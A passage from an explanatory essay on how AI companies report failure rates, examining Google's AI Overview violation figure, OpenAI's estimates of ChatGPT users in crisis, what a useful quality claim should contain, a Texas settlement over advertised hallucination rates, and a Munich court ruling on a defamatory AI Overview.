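A company can reasonably use an average to choose between two models for everyday questions, to check whether an update has made typical answers better or worse, or to decide whether to show an overview for cinema times. A user can rely on it when a mistake would do little harm. It isn't enough for deciding whether to answer questions about drug doses, offer the product to children or remove a safeguard, because those decisions depend on the number of serious failures and on who receives them.

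### Google's figure of one in 7 million

Google reported in May 2024 that content policy violations occurred on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that showed an overview. This is far more informative than "the vast majority" because it includes a type of failure, a denominator and an upper limit.

Google counted overviews with information that was potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against its policies. A false answer that harms nobody presumably doesn't count. Google's figure is therefore compatible with Oumi's later finding that 9% of overviews answered test questions incorrectly, even though the two rates differ by a factor of about 630,000. Google's post gave no rate for ordinary errors.

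If the figure applied to responses, a product with a billion responses a day would have up to about 143 violations a day. But Google counted unique queries, and the conversion depends on how popular the violating queries are. Suppose overviews appear on 7 million different queries and each query is sent ten times on average, which makes 70 million responses. One query produces a violation every time:

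- If one person sends it once, the rate is 1 in 70 million responses.
- If a screenshot spreads and 10,000 people send it, the rate is about 1 in 7,000.

Both cases count as one violating query in 7 million.

The figure also counts only the violations Google found. Google gave it just after describing how it monitors feedback and outside reports. It didn't say whether it also graded a random sample, how many queries it covered, or over what period. If Google found the violations mainly through complaints, the figure leaves out those that nobody complained about. The table shows how much each assumption changes the result.

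| Assumption | Violations a day, at 1 billion responses |
|---|---|
| Violating queries are as popular as others, and Google found every violation | 143 |
| Violating queries are a tenth as popular as the average | 14 |
| Violating queries are 1,000 times as popular as the average | 143,000 |
| Violating queries are as popular as others, and Google found one violation in 100 | 14,300 |

Even the first row leaves out rare-output failures, which a reviewer who looks at each overview once will usually miss.

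The true number in 2024 may have been small. Viral queries attract attention, so Google probably quickly found and removed those violations. But an outsider can't tell whether 14 or 143,000 is closer to the true number, and the figure is now more than two years old.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis, giving each as a share of weekly active users and as a share of messages. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. The table combines that number with the 2.5 billion messages a day that ChatGPT received in mid-2025.

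| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages | Messages a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 250,000 |
| Suicidal thoughts, plans or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 1.25 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 750,000 |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. In the second row, OpenAI's user count includes only people who gave explicit signs of planning or intent, but its message count also includes implicit signs.

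The choice of denominator matters, since signs of psychosis or mania look seven times as rare per message as per user. An average also reveals little about these conversations. By the table's figures, a chatbot that mishandled every message with signs of suicidal thoughts and answered everything else perfectly would still be right 99.95% of the time.

Google's figure counts bad answers, while OpenAI's percentages count people and messages that need an especially good answer, whether or not they get one. Calculating the number of failures would also require the share of those messages that ChatGPT handles badly, which OpenAI did not publish for real traffic. It reported only that an update had cut unsatisfactory responses in conversations about self-harm and suicide by an estimated 65%. If 10% of the 1.25 million responses fell short before the update, about 44,000 a day still would after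 it, or about 4,400 if the earlier share was 1%.

OpenAI also reported that the updated model met its standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%. OpenAI warns that the 9% failure rate doesn't represent ordinary use, because it chose conversations likely to go badly.

The size of the improvement depends on who measures it. For conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, OpenAI's automated grader put compliance at 27% before the update and 92% after, an 89% fall in failures. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found a 39% fall. The two results use different baselines, so they don't contradict each other, but a company could publicize either one. The clinicians agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71–77% of the time, so any failure rate here depends partly on whose judgement the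 company used.

OpenAI acknowledges that such rare messages are hard to count. If a detector wrongly flagged only one ordinary message in 20,000, those errors would make up half of the 0.01% in the first row. The company calls the figures its best current estimates and says they may change materially. Even so, it gave readers two denominators and a breakdown by type of crisis, which is much more informative than the phrase "rare cases" alone.

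### What a useful claim contains

Someone who has to judge a product needs seven things from a claim about its quality:

- **Definition of failure:** what makes a response count as bad, precisely enough for another grader to apply.
- **Denominator:** responses, unique queries, conversations or users, and the dates covered.
- **Sampling method:** how the company chose the responses, and which traffic it left out.
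- **Grader accuracy:** how many failures the grader misses, and how many good responses it flags.
- **Upper confidence limit:** how high the rate could plausibly be, with the number of failures and the sample size.
- **Breakdown:** separate results by severity and by topic.
- **Comparison:** results for an earlier version, ordinary search results or another alternative, graded in the same way.

Xu and colleagues come close to this standard. They defined five degrees of support for a claim, published the number of claims in each, described how they chose queries, and tested their grader. They estimated that the grader was right about 95.6% of the time, but people had checked only 20 verdicts of each type. For claims with clear support, which made up 85% of the total, 19 of the 20 checked verdicts were right, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%. The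 program that split overviews into claims also missed about a sixth of the facts in them, so nobody checked those. The study doesn't rate severity, so naming the wrong ticket seller counts the same as giving the wrong dose.

Suppose a company says, "The vast majority of our chatbot's answers to health questions are accurate." With invented numbers, a useful version would be:

> In October 2026 we took a random sample of 30,000 from all our chatbot's responses to health questions in the United States. We counted a response as a failure if it could lead a reasonable reader to delay needed care or take a harmful dose. Doctors found 12 failures, and a second doctor confirmed each one. The doctors caught 90% of the known failures we had mixed in, so we estimate a rate of 4.4 failures per 10,000 responses, with a 95% upper limit of 7.2. One of the 12 could have caused permanent harm. Seven were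 among the 6,000 responses about medicines. For the same questions, doctors found 21 failures in the top ordinary search results.

If health questions make up 2% of a billion responses a day, about 8,900 of those responses fail daily, and possibly 14,400. Responses about medicines fail more than five times as often as the rest, so the company should work on those first. The chatbot did better than the search results, with 12 failures to their 21, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

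The reader can also see how uncertain the company's estimates are. The doctors found only one failure that could cause permanent harm, which is too few to estimate how often such failures happen, and the sample is consistent with up to about 3,500 a day. The upper limits also assume that the doctors catch exactly 90% of failures, but they may be worse at noticing unfamiliar failures than the ones the company planted.

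Reading the sample once, at one response a minute, would take 500 hours, which is feasible for a large company. Bad publicity is probably the bigger obstacle. A company that published these numbers would risk headlines about 9,000 harmful answers a day, while a competitor that said only that "the vast majority" of its answers were good would not. Regulators and large customers therefore have a reason to ask every company for the same information.

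### What courts and regulators have asked for

Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises hospital patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. Texas's attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The two sides settled in September 2024, and Pieces denied any violation, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024). If Pieces advertises such a figure, the settlement requires it to define the figure and disclose how it was calculated, or to hire an independent auditor, Fox reports in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*.

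These terms cover the definition and the method, and the method matters a great deal at a rate this low. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate was per summary, up to about 54 of them could contain a severe hallucination. By the rule of three, the company would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries and find none to support the claim. If the rate was per sentence, many more summaries could contain one. The settlement binds only Pieces and doesn't set a maximum failure rate.

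The German case concerned individual answers. On 20 January 2026, somebody searched for a Munich publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "yes" and said the business was known for dubious practices. It had confused two related publishers with other companies, and none of the linked pages made that connection. The publishers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints at that email address and pointed them to an online form. They used the form, but a similar overview still appeared on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

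LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled for the publishers on most points on 28 May, and the decision became widely known in June. It issued a preliminary injunction that forbids Google to repeat the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* sets out the main reasoning:

1. An overview is Google's own statement, because it evaluates the sources and answers in its own words and structure.
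2. These overviews contained claims that none of the sources made.
3. If Google weren't responsible, the victims would have no effective remedy, since the owners of the linked pages hadn't made the false statements.

German courts had treated ordinary search results more leniently because a search engine can't check every page it links to. The Munich court held that Google can check an overview, at least by comparing it with the pages it draws on. It also rejected Google's argument that users can follow the links and verify the answer themselves, observing that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to do that.

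The publishers didn't need to show that Google was at fault, and the share of overviews that are accurate played no part in the court's reasoning. Under this approach, a company that reduced defamatory overviews to one in 10 million could still be liable for each one, though fewer people would be able to sue.

The ruling concerns false statements that damage a business's reputation, so it doesn't settle who is responsible when an overview gives a patient bad advice. It also isn't final. So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google is set to appeal. Because the publishers had complained, the court didn't decide whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains. It did decide that after a complaint, Google can't limit its checks to obvious violations.

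The court doesn't require Google to publish a failure rate or report incidents to a regulator. It found that the EU's AI Act didn't govern the dispute, because the Act offered the publishers at most a complaint to a supervisory authority, in addition to their ordinary legal rights. The OECD's monitor doesn't replace a reporting duty, since its entry on the health answers draws on news coverage, and failures that no journalist hears about are unlikely to appear there.

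The injunction still gives Google a strong reason to monitor these answers. Google argued that the overviews had changed and the false statements would not recur. The court disagreed, because Google hadn't signed a binding undertaking and nobody could rule out that the algorithms would produce the statements again. The statements may now appear only rarely, so one good answer is little evidence that they have stopped. By the rule of three, Google would need about 3,000 clean results to show that they appear in fewer than 1 in 1,000 overviews for that search. A filter that blocks overviews for the publishers' names would take less work than monitoring and be more reliable, but it would protect only the two companies that went to court.
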